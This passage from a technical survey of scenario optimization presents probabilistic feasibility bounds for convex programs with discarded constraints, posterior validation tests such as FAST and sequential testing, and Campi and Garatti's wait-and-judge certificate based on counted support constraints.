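Campi and Garatti applied the theorem to 2,000 points in the plane, drawn from a distribution assumed to be unknown. As in the 2008 strip example, they looked for the narrowest strip that contains all the points, but with a cubic polynomial as its centre line instead of a straight line. The variables are the polynomial's four coefficients and the strip's width, so d = 5.

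They then discarded points greedily, up to 90 in all, and calculated ε from the theorem with β = 10⁻¹⁰ for each value of k:

| k | Strip width | Share of the sample outside | Certified ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.08 | 0% | 0.017 |
| 10 | 4.32 | 0.5% | 0.031 |
| 20 | 3.90 | 1.0% | 0.041 |
| 30 | 3.46 | 1.5% | 0.051 |
| 40 | 3.08 | 2.0% | 0.059 |
| 50 | 2.84 | 2.5% | 0.068 |
| 60 | 2.54 | 3.0% | 0.075 |
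| 70 | 2.36 | 3.5% | 0.083 |
| 80 | 2.14 | 4.0% | 0.090 |
| 90 | 2.06 | 4.5% | 0.097 |

The first ten discards reduce the width by 29% and raise ε by 0.014. The last ten reduce the width by only 4% and raise ε by 0.007. A user might stop at k = 10 for more reliable predictions or continue to k = 80 for narrower ones.

At k = 90 the certified level of 9.7% is about twice the 4.5% of sampled points that lie outside the strip. The 4.5% is somewhat optimistic, because the strip was fitted to leave out those points. Most of the gap, however, comes from the very small β. Removing the binomial factor, which is about 3 million here, would lower the certified level only to about 8.4%.

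A user who picks k after seeing the widths needs all ten guarantees to hold at once, because the widths depend on the sample. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of the ten β's, or 10⁻⁹, so the certified ε in whichever row the user picks is correct with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. Setting β = 10⁻¹¹ in each row would bring the total back to 10⁻¹⁰ and raise the certified ε at k = 90 by only about 0.002.

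### Calafiore's parallel result

Calafiore derived the same bound independently, and learned of Campi and Garatti's then unpublished work only after submitting his own. His proof requires that the rule not depend on the order in which the scenarios were drawn. Instead of assuming that every program has a solution, it makes a weaker assumption about the positions of the constraints. If some samples can make the program infeasible, the bound holds with d + 1 in place of d, because an infeasible program can have d + 1 support constraints.

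The extra 1 is necessary. Campi and Garatti remarked in 2008, without a proof, that their bound extends to problems in which some samples have no solution. Calafiore gives a counterexample with one variable to be minimized. Each scenario requires either x ≥ 1 or −2 ≤ x ≤ −1, with probability 1/2 each, and the user draws two scenarios. Half the time the draws conflict. Otherwise they are identical, and the solution fails on a new draw with probability 1/2. So the probability that a solution exists and has V > 0.4 is 0.5, which exceeds the 2008 bound of 0.6² = 0.36 for d = 1. Replacing d with d + 1 raises the bound to 0.84. Max-min problems avoid the difficulty, since a low enough level t satisfies any finite set of constraints.

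Calafiore also computed how many scenarios a user can discard. For d = 5, ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁹, in problems that always have a solution, the largest values of k are:

| N | Largest k | k/N |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 2,000 | 96 | 4.8% |
| 5,000 | 322 | 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 735 | 7.4% |
| 40,000 | 3,426 | 8.6% |

The share of discarded scenarios approaches ε as N grows. Campi and Garatti prove this from an explicit formula, which permits any k up to

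εN − d + 1 − √(2εN ln((εN)^(d−1)/β)).

The first term grows in proportion to N and the square root grows more slowly, so k/N tends to ε. No method could do better, since a solution that fails on 10% of the distribution will fail on about 10% of a very large sample. The formula is easy to use but conservative. For the regression with ε = 0.097, it permits 59 discards, whereas solving the theorem's inequality numerically permits 90.

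For small ε, discarding requires large samples. At ε = 0.01, Calafiore's calculations allow no discards with 2,000 scenarios, 5 with 5,000 and 237 with 40,000. He also gives a formula for the sample size when the user fixes k first:

N ≥ (2/ε) ln(1/β) + (4/ε)(k + d − 1).

For k = 100, d = 5, ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁹, this gives 4,575 scenarios, compared with 2,057 from the exact inequality.

The bound also depends less on the structure of the problem when k is large. If a problem has d = 5 but only three support constraints, using d in the bound rather than the number of support constraints increases the number of terms in the sum from three to five without discarding, and from 93 to 95 with 90 discards.

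### Choosing which scenarios to discard

The theorem gives the same certified ε for every permitted rule, so the choice of rule affects only the objective and the computing time.

Optimal removal discards the k scenarios whose removal improves the objective most. Trying every set of k scenarios requires solving C(N, k) programs. Calafiore cites faster algorithms whose running time grows like N k^d, so they are practical when d is small.

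Greedy removal drops one scenario at a time. At each step the user tests the constraints active at the current solution, usually d of them, and drops the one whose removal improves the objective most. Removing k scenarios this way requires solving about kd + 1 programs.

A faster rule uses the Lagrange multipliers, numbers that a solver returns along with the solution. The multiplier of a constraint measures how fast the objective would improve if the user relaxed that constraint slightly. Dropping the constraint with the largest multiplier at each step requires solving only k + 1 programs. But removing a constraint altogether can have a different effect from relaxing it slightly.

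Finally, the user can drop all the active constraints at once and solve again. If there are d of them each time, this takes k/d + 1 programs. For the regression, with N = 2,000, d = 5 and k = 90, the numbers are:

| Rule | Programs to solve |
|---|---|
| Optimal, trying every set | about 10¹⁵⁸ |
| Greedy | 451 |
| Largest multiplier | 91 |
| All active constraints at once | 19 |

The results can differ even in a small case, such as finding the shortest interval that contains five of the seven numbers 0, 1, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 12. Greedy removal first drops 12, which shortens the interval by 2, because dropping 0 would shorten it by only 1. It then drops 10 for the same reason, leaving the interval from 0 to 8, with length 8. Dropping 0 and 1 is optimal and leaves the interval from 6 to 12, with length 6. Greedy removal misses this solution because dropping 1 gives its large reduction only after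 0 is gone. Dropping both active constraints, 0 and 12, leaves the interval from 1 to 10, with length 9.

Campi and Garatti mention a compromise between greedy and optimal removal, which is to remove the best small group of scenarios at each step. Later work instead allows any constraint to be violated but adds a penalty to the objective for violations, so it needs no separate removal rule.

### How close the objective comes to the chance-constrained optimum

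A certified ε does not tell the user whether a better decision with the same violation level exists. For optimal removal, Campi and Garatti proved a second theorem that compares the objective with the best attainable one. Let J(ε) be the lowest cost in the chance-constrained program with violation level ε, and let ν be a margin between 0 and ε. If

C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, k + d − 1,

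plus

Σ C(N, i) (ε − ν)^i (1 − ε + ν)^(N−i), summed over i = k + 1, …, N,

is at most β, then with probability at least 1 − β the solution has V ≤ ε and costs no more than J(ε − ν).

The first expression is the earlier bound on the probability that V exceeds ε. The second comes from the best decision for the chance-constrained program with level ε − ν. This decision violates each sampled scenario's constraint with probability at most ε − ν. If it violates at most k of the N constraints, optimal removal could discard those scenarios and reach a cost no higher than J(ε − ν). The cost after optimal removal can therefore exceed J(ε − ν) only if the decision violates more than k constraints, and the second expression bounds the probability of this.

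In the uniform example with 552 draws and 93 discards, the optimal rule is to discard the largest draws. For ε = 0.2 and ν = 0.05, the two expressions add up to 0.1352, so with probability about 86%, V is at most 0.2 and x is at most 0.85, the chance-constrained optimum for ε = 0.15. In most of the remaining 14% of samples, x exceeds 0.85.

The margin ν can be as small as the user likes if N is large enough. The first expression is small when k is sufficiently below εN, and the second is small when k is sufficiently above (ε − ν)N. The random variation in both counts grows only like the square root of N, up to logarithmic factors, so for large N some k satisfies both conditions. The theorem requires optimal removal, which is computationally difficult, and Campi and Garatti regard the result as mainly of theoretical interest.

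Calafiore proved that, with high probability, the cost after optimal removal lies between J(ε) and J(ε₁) for a chosen ε₁ below ε. He also derived an upper limit on the cost for arbitrary removal rules, but in that case ε₁ is only about β/(N − k). With N = 2,000, k = 96 and β = 10⁻⁹, that is about 5 × 10⁻¹³, so the guarantee limits the cost only to that of an almost completely robust decision. A user of greedy removal therefore has a sound certificate for V but little assurance that the objective is near the best possible. The solver does report the objective value, so the user can judge whether it is good enough.

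### Removing scenarios in batches

The binomial factor is the price of allowing any rule. Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2020), in *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints*, eliminated it by fixing the rule. In a fully supported problem, the user solves the program, discards all d support constraints, and repeats this until k scenarios are gone, where k is a multiple of d. The bound for the final solution is

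probability that V(x*) > ε ≤ Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, k + d − 1.

The proof extends the classification argument from 2008. The support constraints of all the stages, including the last, form a set of k + d scenarios. Running the procedure on this set alone gives the same solution at every stage as running it on all N. Learning theorists call such a set a compression set. Romao and colleagues show that no other set of k + d scenarios has this property. Each sample therefore belongs to exactly one class, as in the 2008 proof, but k + d scenarios determine the result instead of d.

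The probability that a new scenario would change the solution at some stage therefore has the Beta distribution with parameters k + d and N − k − d + 1. A new scenario that violates the final solution would change the procedure's result, so V is at most this probability, which gives the bound.

This argument holds even if the final solution satisfies some of the discarded constraints. With two or more variables, a constraint that supported an early solution can be satisfied again after other removals move the solution. V can then be smaller than the probability of a change at some stage, but the bound still holds.

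Romao and colleagues check the result on the uniform example. The support constraint at each stage is the largest remaining draw, so after k removals x* is the (k + 1)-th largest of the N draws. V exceeds ε exactly when at most k draws lie above 1 − ε, and the probability of this is

Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, k.

With d = 1 this is exactly the new bound, and also exactly the older one, because the binomial factor is then 1. For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, a user with 1,000 draws can discard 20. V then averages 2.1%, compared with 0.37% for the 270 draws that suffice without discarding.

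The two bounds first differ at d = 2. For the shortest interval, each batch consists of the smallest and the largest remaining number, so k removals always take k/2 points from each end. Romao and colleagues calculate directly that V exceeds ε with probability equal to the sum from i = 0 to k + 1. The older bound is k + 1 times as large because it also covers rules that look at the data before choosing how many points to remove from each end.

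These examples also show that the new bound is tight, meaning that no smaller bound in terms of N, k, d and ε can hold for all problems under this procedure. More generally, the bound holds with equality for fully supported problems in which any solution based on d of the remaining scenarios violates each support constraint removed earlier. Romao and colleagues give no method for checking whether a given problem meets this condition.

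Campi and Garatti had already shown that no bound covering all problems and all permitted rules can be smaller than the same sum. Their argument used a rule that picks the candidate solution with the highest violation probability. This rule requires knowing P, as the journal version, *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints* (2022), points out, whereas batch removal needs only the sample.

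### What the batch bound gains

Romao and colleagues compared the bounds using a production problem in which a manufacturer makes one good at d plants and wants to maximize total output. The supply of each resource is fixed, but the amounts needed per unit are random. They used 2,000 scenarios and β = 10⁻⁶.

With two plants and 20 discards, the batch formula lowers the guaranteed ε only slightly, from about 0.028 under the older formula to about 0.026.

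With ten plants the binomial factor is much larger. At ε = 0.08 the older bound permits 59 discards and the batch bound permits 90, after rounding down to a multiple of ten. The additional discards improved output by about 4% at the same certified level. There was no improvement at ε = 0.03 or below. At ε = 0.03, for example, the batch formula would permit 18 discards, but only ten of them make up a complete batch.

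The procedure also saves computing time. To discard 100 scenarios with d = 10, it solves 11 programs, while greedy removal solves 1,101 by Romao and colleagues' count, or 1,001 by Calafiore's formula.

### What batch removal costs

Greedy removal can drop only the most restrictive of the d support constraints, while batch removal must drop all d, including some whose removal improves the objective little. Batch removal may therefore reach a worse objective for the same k, as it does for the seven numbers above. Whether the additional discards make up for this depends on the problem, and Romao and colleagues caution that the 4% gain may not carry over to other cases.

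When a problem is not fully supported, the procedure may also discard scenarios whose removal does not improve the objective. If a stage has fewer than d support constraints, the procedure fills the batch with other scenarios, chosen by numerical labels that the user assigned in advance. In an illustration with d = 2, a single constraint determines the first solution, so the procedure discards that constraint and the scenario labelled 1. The bound holds for any labelling, but the final solution can depend on the labelling. The extension to these problems requires the support constraints alone to determine the solution at every stage. It bounds only the violation probability and has no counterpart to the optimality theorem.

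The restriction to multiples of d is hard to remove. In *Probabilistic feasibility guarantees for convex scenario programs with an arbitrary number of discarded constraints* (2023), Romao, Margellos and Papachristodoulou extended the procedure to any k for fully supported problems. After the last complete batch, the user discards just enough of the current support constraints to reach k, again in label order. The guarantee is better than the 2010 bound but weaker than the batch formula would give if it held for every k.

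Romao and colleagues explain the loss with an example where d = 2 and k = 1. The first solution has two support constraints, and the user drops one. If the other is still a support constraint of the new solution, three scenarios (k + d) determine both stages. But the new solution may have two entirely different support constraints, in which case determining both stages takes four scenarios. In general, the compression set is as large as it would be if k were rounded up to the next multiple of d. With d = 10, discarding 18 scenarios requires a set of 30, the same as discarding 20. They conclude that there is no reason to stop partway through a batch, except in special cases that are hard to recognize beforehand.

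## Testing solutions on fresh samples, 2008 to 2025

The bounds for enforced and discarded constraints certify a solution using the same scenarios that produced it, and the required sample size grows with the number of variables d. If new scenarios are easy to obtain, for instance from a simulator, the user can instead solve a small scenario program and test the solution on fresh draws. A test only evaluates f(x, δ) once per draw, which is usually much faster than adding a constraint to an optimization problem.

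### The test bound

Suppose a decision x has V(x) > ε. It satisfies each fresh draw with probability less than 1 − ε, so it satisfies M independent draws with probability less than (1 − ε)^M. Setting this equal to β gives

ε = 1 − β^(1/M).

A user who sees no failures in M draws can certify this ε with confidence parameter β. The argument requires only that the M draws are independent and were not used to choose x. It does not assume convexity, and the formula does not contain d.

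For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the test takes 1,375 draws. If the user solves with 20 scenarios per variable, the totals compare with the a priori bound as follows:

| d | A priori sample | Scenarios for solving | Scenarios for testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,260 | 200 | 1,375 | 1,575 |
| 100 | 15,464 | 2,000 | 1,375 | 3,375 |

The smaller totals are enough only if the solution passes, and a solution based on so few scenarios rarely does. In a fully supported problem, the solution of the first N scenarios satisfies the next M only if all d support constraints of the combined sample are among the first N. The probability of this is C(N, d)/C(N + M, d), which is about one in a billion when d = 10, N = 200 and M = 1,375. For the solution to pass half the time, the user would need to solve with about 19,000 scenarios, far more than the a priori bound requires.

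### Allowing some failures

A test can also tolerate failures. If x violates r of the M draws, the certified ε is the value for which

Σ C(M, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(M−i), summed over i = 0, …, r,

equals β. A decision with V = ε produces r failures or fewer with exactly this probability. Statisticians call the result the Clopper–Pearson bound. Shang and You, in *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests*, calculate it for 10 failures in 100 draws. With β = 10⁻⁶ it gives ε = 30.45%, while a simpler formula based on the Chernoff bound gives 36.28%.

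The sum is the same as in the 2008 theorem, with r + 1 in place of d. Allowing nine failures at ε = 0.01 therefore requires 3,260 test draws, the same number that the a priori bound requires for ten variables.

For example, suppose the user solves a fully supported problem with d = 10 on 2,000 scenarios. V then averages 0.5%, so 10,000 test draws produce about 50 failures, and the user can certify ε ≈ 0.92%. The user optimizes over 2,000 scenarios instead of 3,260 but draws 12,000 in total. This is worthwhile when draws are easy to obtain and optimization is slow.

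### FAST: correcting the level instead of rejecting the decision

Carè, Garatti and Campi, in *FAST*, avoid the problem of failed tests by adjusting the solution until it passes. Their algorithm applies to problems that minimize a worst-case cost, where the level variable is the highest cost over the scenarios. It has two steps:

1. Solve the scenario program with N scenarios to obtain a decision x and a level. As a rule of thumb, N is 20 times the number of variables other than the level.
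2. Keep x, draw M more scenarios, and raise the level to the highest cost of x over all N + M.

In a max-min problem, the second step lowers the guaranteed level to the lowest utility that x attains. It involves no further optimization. The guarantee is

probability that V > ε ≤ (1 − ε)^M × Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, d − 1.

To see why, fix x and let t₀ be the level that its cost exceeds with probability ε. The final level is too low only if the first solve produced a level below t₀ and all M new costs also lie below t₀. The 2008 theorem bounds the probability of the first event, and the second has probability at most (1 − ε)^M. The combined bound is exact for fully supported problems in which the cost of each decision has a continuous distribution.

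When N is small, the sum is close to 1 and the new draws provide almost all of the guarantee. The user can then choose M from (1 − ε)^M ≤ β alone. This is the same bound as for the test, except that every decision now passes and the level is worse.

Carè and colleagues tried the algorithm on a production problem with five machines and ten products. The 50 decision variables are the amounts of time that each machine spends on each product, and the level brings d to 51. Demand and machine productivity are random, and the objective is production and storage cost minus revenue. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁹ the results were:

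| Method | Scenarios for solving | Further scenarios | Guaranteed cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scenario program | 10,580 | none | −458.72 | 7,760 s |
| FAST | 1,000 | 2,062 | −453.77 | 95 s |

FAST was about 80 times faster, and its guaranteed cost was about 1% worse. This is a single instance, but in any problem a user can bound the loss without solving the large program. The first step used 1,000 scenarios and gave a minimum cost of −477.96. Adding scenarios to those 1,000 cannot lower the minimum, so FAST's cost can be at most 24.19 higher than that of a program that includes them. The actual difference was 4.95.

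For general constraints, there may be no level to raise. The user must then know one decision that satisfies the constraint for every δ, such as a controller that does nothing in a system that is already stable. The second step moves the solution in a straight line towards this decision until it satisfies all M new constraints. Because the constraints are convex, one that holds at some point on the line also holds at every later point, so a one-dimensional search finds the stopping point. If the known decision is far from the solution, the move can make the objective much worse.

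### Solving and testing until a solution passes

Another response to a failed test is to find a new candidate and test again. Each test can pass a bad decision with probability up to β, so after 100 tests the total risk could be as high as 100β. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized methods for design of uncertain systems*, keep the total at β by giving each test a share of it. For example, test j can receive 6β/(π²j²), because these shares add up to β over infinitely many tests. Their procedure is:

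1. Find a candidate by any method.
2. Set the number of failures allowed in this round, and calculate the number of test draws from that number and the round's share of β.
3. Draw a completely fresh test sample and count the failures.
4. Accept the candidate if the count is within the limit. Otherwise return to the first step.

The required sample size grows slowly from one test to the next. With ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁶ and no failures allowed, the first test takes 1,432 draws, the tenth 1,892 and the hundredth 2,353. Oishi had proposed this zero-failure version in 2007.

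Strict tests can reject every candidate even though acceptable decisions exist. Alamo and colleagues give an example in which x must lie in [0, 1] and satisfy x ≤ δ, with δ uniform on [−0.08, 1]. The decision least likely to fail is x = 0, which fails with probability 0.074 and so is acceptable at ε = 0.1. But with β = 10⁻⁴ the first strict test has 98 draws, and x = 0 passes it with probability about 0.0005. Later tests are longer and harder to pass. However the procedure chooses its candidates, the probability that it accepts none of them in a million rounds is above 0.99. If the number of allowed failures grows with the number of rounds, the procedure eventually accepts a solution with probability 1, provided it keeps finding candidates with V sufficiently below ε.

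Their numerical comparison fitted a band around a damped oscillation with two unknown coefficients. Polynomials of degree 15 in time described the band's centre and width, which gave 32 variables. The sequential method first solved the problem with 500 scenarios, and the solution failed a strict test on 1,432 draws. The method then added these draws to the 500 scenarios and solved the problem again. The new solution passed a test that allowed one failure in 2,231 draws.

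A third method built 400 candidate bands from 1,981 scenarios, using 20 polynomial degrees and 20 scalings of the width, and tested them all on another 1,981. Several candidates can share a test sample if the user divides β by their number. Since the sample size depends on the logarithm of β, 400 candidates need only about 600 more test draws than one. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶ the results were:

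| Method | Total scenarios | Average half-width of the band |
|---|---|---|
| A priori scenario bound | 7,090 | 0.961 |
| 400 candidates | 3,962 | 0.984 |
| Sequential testing | 4,163 | 0.941 |

Sequential testing used fewer scenarios than the a priori bound at this level. But the a priori figure comes from an explicit formula, and solving the exact inequality would lower it to about 6,620. At ε = 0.1, sequential testing used more scenarios (988) than the a priori bound (488). Alamo and colleagues report one width per method and level, so small differences in width may be due to chance.

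ROBIST (robust optimization by iterative scenario sampling and statistical testing) similarly separates generating candidates from evaluating them. It generates candidates by repeatedly optimizing over small sets of scenarios and evaluates them with statistical tests on larger sets. As with the 400 bands, the work needed for certification depends on the number of candidates and test draws instead of d.

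### Cannon's exact distribution after a test

These tests use no prior information about the candidate, although the 2008 theorem already gives the distribution of V for the solution of a fully supported problem. *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds* (Cannon, 2017) combines that distribution with the test result.

After a solve with N scenarios, the density of V at v is proportional to v^(d−1) (1 − v)^(N−d). A solution with violation probability v produces r failures in M draws with probability proportional to v^r (1 − v)^(M−r). Multiplying the two gives the density of V once the user knows r, which is a Beta distribution with parameters d + r and N + M − d − r + 1. Therefore,

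probability that V > ε, given r failures = Σ C(N + M, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N+M−i), summed over i = 0, …, r + d − 1.

This is Campi and Garatti's bound for discarding r of N + M scenarios, but without the binomial factor, because here the random split between solving and testing decides which scenarios the solution violates. Cannon compared the two bounds for problems with one to ten support constraints and solutions that violate a quarter of all the scenarios. For 200 or more scenarios, the 5% and 95% confidence limits on V were more than twice as far apart with the older bound as with the newer one.

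He uses the result to find a solution that is neither too risky nor too cautious, meaning that its V lies in a chosen interval. The user works out which failure counts would place V in the interval with the required confidence, then chooses N to make such a count as likely as possible. Since V averages d/(N + 1), a target of V near 20% with d = 10 requires only about 50 scenarios per solve. The user then repeats the solve and the test enough times to make an acceptable count likely. If each trial has a 30% chance of success, nine trials give at least one success with probability about 96%.

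For fully supported problems, repetition does not weaken the guarantee, because the guarantee holds for each failure count separately. Cannon also states it as an upper bound for other convex problems, with the largest possible number of support constraints in place of d. A one-variable example shows that this extension can fail. Suppose the user minimizes x ≥ 0, and each scenario imposes no constraint with probability 0.98 and otherwise requires x ≥ δ, with δ uniform on [0, 1]. The user solves the problem with 10 scenarios and tests the solution on 100 fresh ones.

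There are two ways to see no failures:

- None of the 110 scenarios imposes a constraint, which has probability 0.108. The solution is then x = 0, with V = 2%.
- Some scenarios impose constraints, and the largest δ is among the first 10. This has probability 0.081.

Given a test without failures, V is therefore 2% with probability 0.108/0.189, or 57%, whereas the formula with d = 1 would give a probability of at most 12% that V exceeds 1.9%. A user who repeated the procedure until a test had no failures would get a solution with V = 2% more than half the time. The method of Alamo and colleagues remains valid for such problems because it applies the test bound to each candidate and limits the total risk over all rounds.

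### Combining the test with the number of support constraints

Shang and You derive a bound for convex problems that need not be fully supported. The user solves with N scenarios, counts the support constraints s, tests the solution on M draws and counts the failures r. The certified level is ε = 1 − t, where t is the number between 0 and 1 that solves

β/(N + 1) × Σ C(m, s) t^(m−s), summed over m = s, …, N,

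= C(N, s) t^(N−s) × Σ C(M, i) (1 − t)^i t^(M−i), summed over i = 0, …, r.

The last sum is the probability of at most r failures when V = 1 − t. Fewer failures make this sum smaller, which lowers ε. Without a test, the sum equals 1, and the equation gives a certificate from the support constraints alone.

The main experiment designed a controller for the sideways motion of an aircraft with 12 uncertain parameters, each varying by up to 10%. The problem has 18 variables. In one run with N = M = 500 and β = 10⁻⁶, the solution had three support constraints and failed on two test draws. The certified levels were:

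| Information used | Certified ε |
|---|---|
| N and d only | 8.89% |
| Support constraints | 4.86% |
| Test | 3.76% |
| Support constraints and test | 2.68% |

Shang and You then repeated the experiment 2,000 times for each combination of sample sizes and estimated the true V from 100,000 further draws. The table shows by how many percentage points each bound exceeded it on average:

| N | M | Support constraints | Test | Both |
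|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 18.18 | 16.92 | 10.25 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 18.18 | 3.67 | 3.36 |
| 500 | 100 | 4.13 | 14.00 | 3.40 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 4.13 | 2.23 | 1.65 |

The combined bound was the closest in every case. The support constraints contribute most when the test is small and add almost nothing when it is large.

The guarantee covers one solve followed by one test. It does not cover repeating the test until the result is satisfactory, and it does not apply specifically to the runs that produce a particular s and r. The user can recalculate the bound as new observations arrive, and each success lowers it while each failure raises it. But the guarantee does not cover stopping as soon as the bound looks good, because that is also a way of repeating the test until the result is satisfactory.

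### When scenarios are scarce

The case for testing is weaker when scenarios are observations that the user cannot produce at will, such as patient records, because every record held back for the test is unavailable for the design. Carè and colleagues themselves describe observations as a limited and valuable resource, and give this as a reason to reduce the total number of scenarios.

In the earlier one-variable example with 100 records and β = 10⁻⁶, designing with all of them certifies ε ≈ 13%. If the user designs with 50 and tests on the other 50, a test without failures certifies only 24.1%. The test has no failures only half the time, because the largest record is equally likely to be in either half.

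The aircraft example suggests a similar conclusion for a larger problem. If the user had used all 1,000 scenarios in the design and again found three support constraints, those constraints alone would have certified 2.46%, slightly better than the 2.68% from the split sample. But the optimization problem would have been larger and the controller more cautious. Holding scenarios back therefore makes most sense when the solver cannot handle them all, or when they arrive after the design is complete.

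### Sample average approximation

Luedtke and Ahmed's *A sample approximation approach for optimization with probabilistic constraints* (2008) handles chance constraints by sample average approximation, which replaces the unknown distribution P with the sample. The user minimizes the objective while violating at most a chosen share α of the N sampled constraints. If α = k/N, this is the same as optimally removing up to k scenarios. The solver chooses which constraints to violate, usually with one yes-or-no variable per scenario. Cannon notes that branch-and-bound methods, which search systematically through these choices, can solve the problem exactly, but that the computation grows rapidly with N and k.

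The approach can handle non-convex problems with a finite number of possible decisions. A decision with V > ε violates at most k of the N constraints with probability less than

Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, k.

Multiplying this by the number of possible decisions bounds the probability that any bad decision meets the sample requirement. Alamo and colleagues use the same argument for their 400 candidates. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. Fifty yes-or-no choices allow about 10¹⁵ decisions, but about 4,800 scenarios are enough for ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁶ and k = 0.

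A test can certify that a decision is safe enough, but it doesn't show whether another safe decision has a lower objective value. Following Luedtke and Ahmed, Cannon uses scenario programs to bound the optimal value from below. The best chance-constrained decision satisfies N sampled constraints with probability at least (1 − ε)^N, and whenever it does, the scenario program's optimal value is no higher than the chance-constrained optimum. For ε = 0.05 and N = 20, this probability is at least about 36%. If the user solves 16 independent programs of this size, the lowest of their optimal values is therefore at or below the chance-constrained optimum with probability at least 99.9%. The gap between that lowest value and a tested decision's objective value then limits how much the user could still gain by searching further.

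## Certifying a solution by its support constraints, 2016 to 2022

Testing a solution requires fresh scenarios, but the user can also learn about it from the scenarios that produced it, by counting how many are support constraints. This number, s, is at most d and can be much smaller. For example, the aircraft controller in Shang and You's experiment had 18 variables but only three support constraints.

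The 2008 theorem does not use s, so it can certify a much higher ε than necessary when s is below d. Proving an upper limit on s in advance would help, but this is often difficult, and many problems have no limit lower than d. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), a survey of chance-constrained optimization, describes certificates based on the observed s as particularly useful for such problems, and also when the user has too few data to reach the a priori sample size.

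### The wait-and-judge theorem

Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, derived a certificate of this kind. The user solves the scenario program, counts the support constraints, and then calculates a level ε(s) that depends on the count. To find it, let t be the number between 0 and 1 that solves

C(N, s) t^(N−s) = β/(N + 1) × Σ C(m, s) t^(m−s), summed over m = s, …, N,

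and set ε(s) = 1 − t. The theorem, which appeared in print in 2018, states that

probability that V(x*) > ε(s) ≤ β.

It holds for every distribution P and every convex scenario program that has a unique solution and meets a mild non-degeneracy condition, described below. Shang and You's combined bound reduces to the same equation when there is no test.

In the equation, t is 1 − V, the probability that a solution satisfies a new constraint. A solution based on s scenarios satisfies the other m − s scenarios in a sample of m with probability t^(m−s), and there are C(m, s) ways to choose the s scenarios. The left-hand side is the product of these two quantities for the actual sample size N. The right-hand side is β times the average of the same product over all sample sizes from 0 to N, where sizes below s contribute zero. A solution with a high V may well satisfy every constraint in a small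 sample but is unlikely to satisfy all N, so the left-hand side is far below the average when V is high. The threshold ε(s) is the value of V at which the two sides are equal.

The equation has only one solution between 0 and 1, so repeatedly halving the interval finds it. The user tries t = 0.5, keeps the upper half if the left-hand side is smaller than the right and the lower half if it is larger, then tries the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 34 steps the error is below 10⁻¹⁰. Campi and Garatti provide a short program that works with logarithms, because the binomial coefficients can be too large for a computer's usual number format.

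The sum can also be rewritten in terms of coin tosses. If a coin lands heads with probability ε, the equation becomes

(s + 1) × probability of exactly s + 1 heads in N + 1 tosses = β × probability of more than s heads in N + 1 tosses.

The last probability is almost 1 in practice, so a user can check a certificate by computing a single binomial term. For N = 1,000, s = 28 and ε = 0.0671, the probability of exactly 29 heads in 1,001 tosses is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, and multiplying this by 29 gives about 10⁻⁶.

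The following levels are for N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶. The last column shows the level the 2008 theorem would give for a problem with only s variables.

| s | ε(s), with s counted afterwards | ε for a problem with s variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| 28 | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| 50 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| 101 | 16.3% | 15.2% |

The number of variables does not appear in the equation, so these levels apply to problems with any number of variables. Campi and Garatti extend the theorem to problems without a finite number of variables, such as finding the smallest convex region that contains a set of points in the plane. The support constraints are the points at the region's corners. For 250 points from a normal distribution, the region had ten corners, and with β = 10⁻⁶ the certified probability that a new point falls outside was 14.7%. If the points instead come from the edge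 of a circle, every point is a corner and ε = 100%, which is correct because a new point on the circle always falls outside the region.

### Why the certificate is valid

The proof extends the moment equation from 2008. In a fully supported problem, that equation had one unknown function, F, and determined it. When the number of support constraints can vary, there is one unknown function for each possible count s. Let F_s(v) be the probability that, in a sample of s scenarios, all s are support constraints and the solution's violation probability is at most v.

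Every sample of m scenarios has one particular set of support constraints. Adding up the probabilities of all possible sets gives, for every m,

Σ C(m, s) ∫ (1 − v)^(m−s) dF_s(v) = 1, summed over the possible counts s.

The probability of a wrong certificate has the same form, except that m equals N and each integral includes only values of v above ε(s).

These equations no longer determine the functions, which differ between problems, but they still limit the probability of a wrong certificate. Averaging the equations for m = 0, …, N and multiplying by β makes the right-hand side β. On the left, each F_s is now multiplied by β times the average that appears in the definition of ε(s). For every v above ε(s), this factor is at least as large as C(N, s)(1 − v)^(N−s), the factor in the probability of a wrong certificate. That probability is therefore at most β.

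### Why s cannot simply replace d

Substituting the observed s for d in the 2008 formula is wrong, as Campi and Garatti show with a problem in two variables. The task is to find the lowest point in the plane that lies above a set of random curves. Each curve is V-shaped with probability p, and otherwise it is U-shaped and lies lower down. If the sample contains two or more V-shaped curves, the solution lies where two of them cross, so there are two support constraints. There is a single support constraint only if the sample contains one V-shaped curve or none. In either case the solution violates the constraints of all the other V-shaped curves, so V is at least p.

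Suppose N = 100 and p is just above 5%. The 2008 formula with d = 1 implies that V exceeds 5% with probability at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. But the probability of drawing at most one V-shaped curve, and so of seeing one support constraint with V above 5%, is 3.7%, which is the formula's value for d = 2.

The formula fails because an unlucky sample can produce a low count. In a problem that always has one support constraint, a count of one gives no information about the sample. In the problem with the curves, however, a count of one means that the sample contains almost no V-shaped curves, which are the ones the solution will violate.

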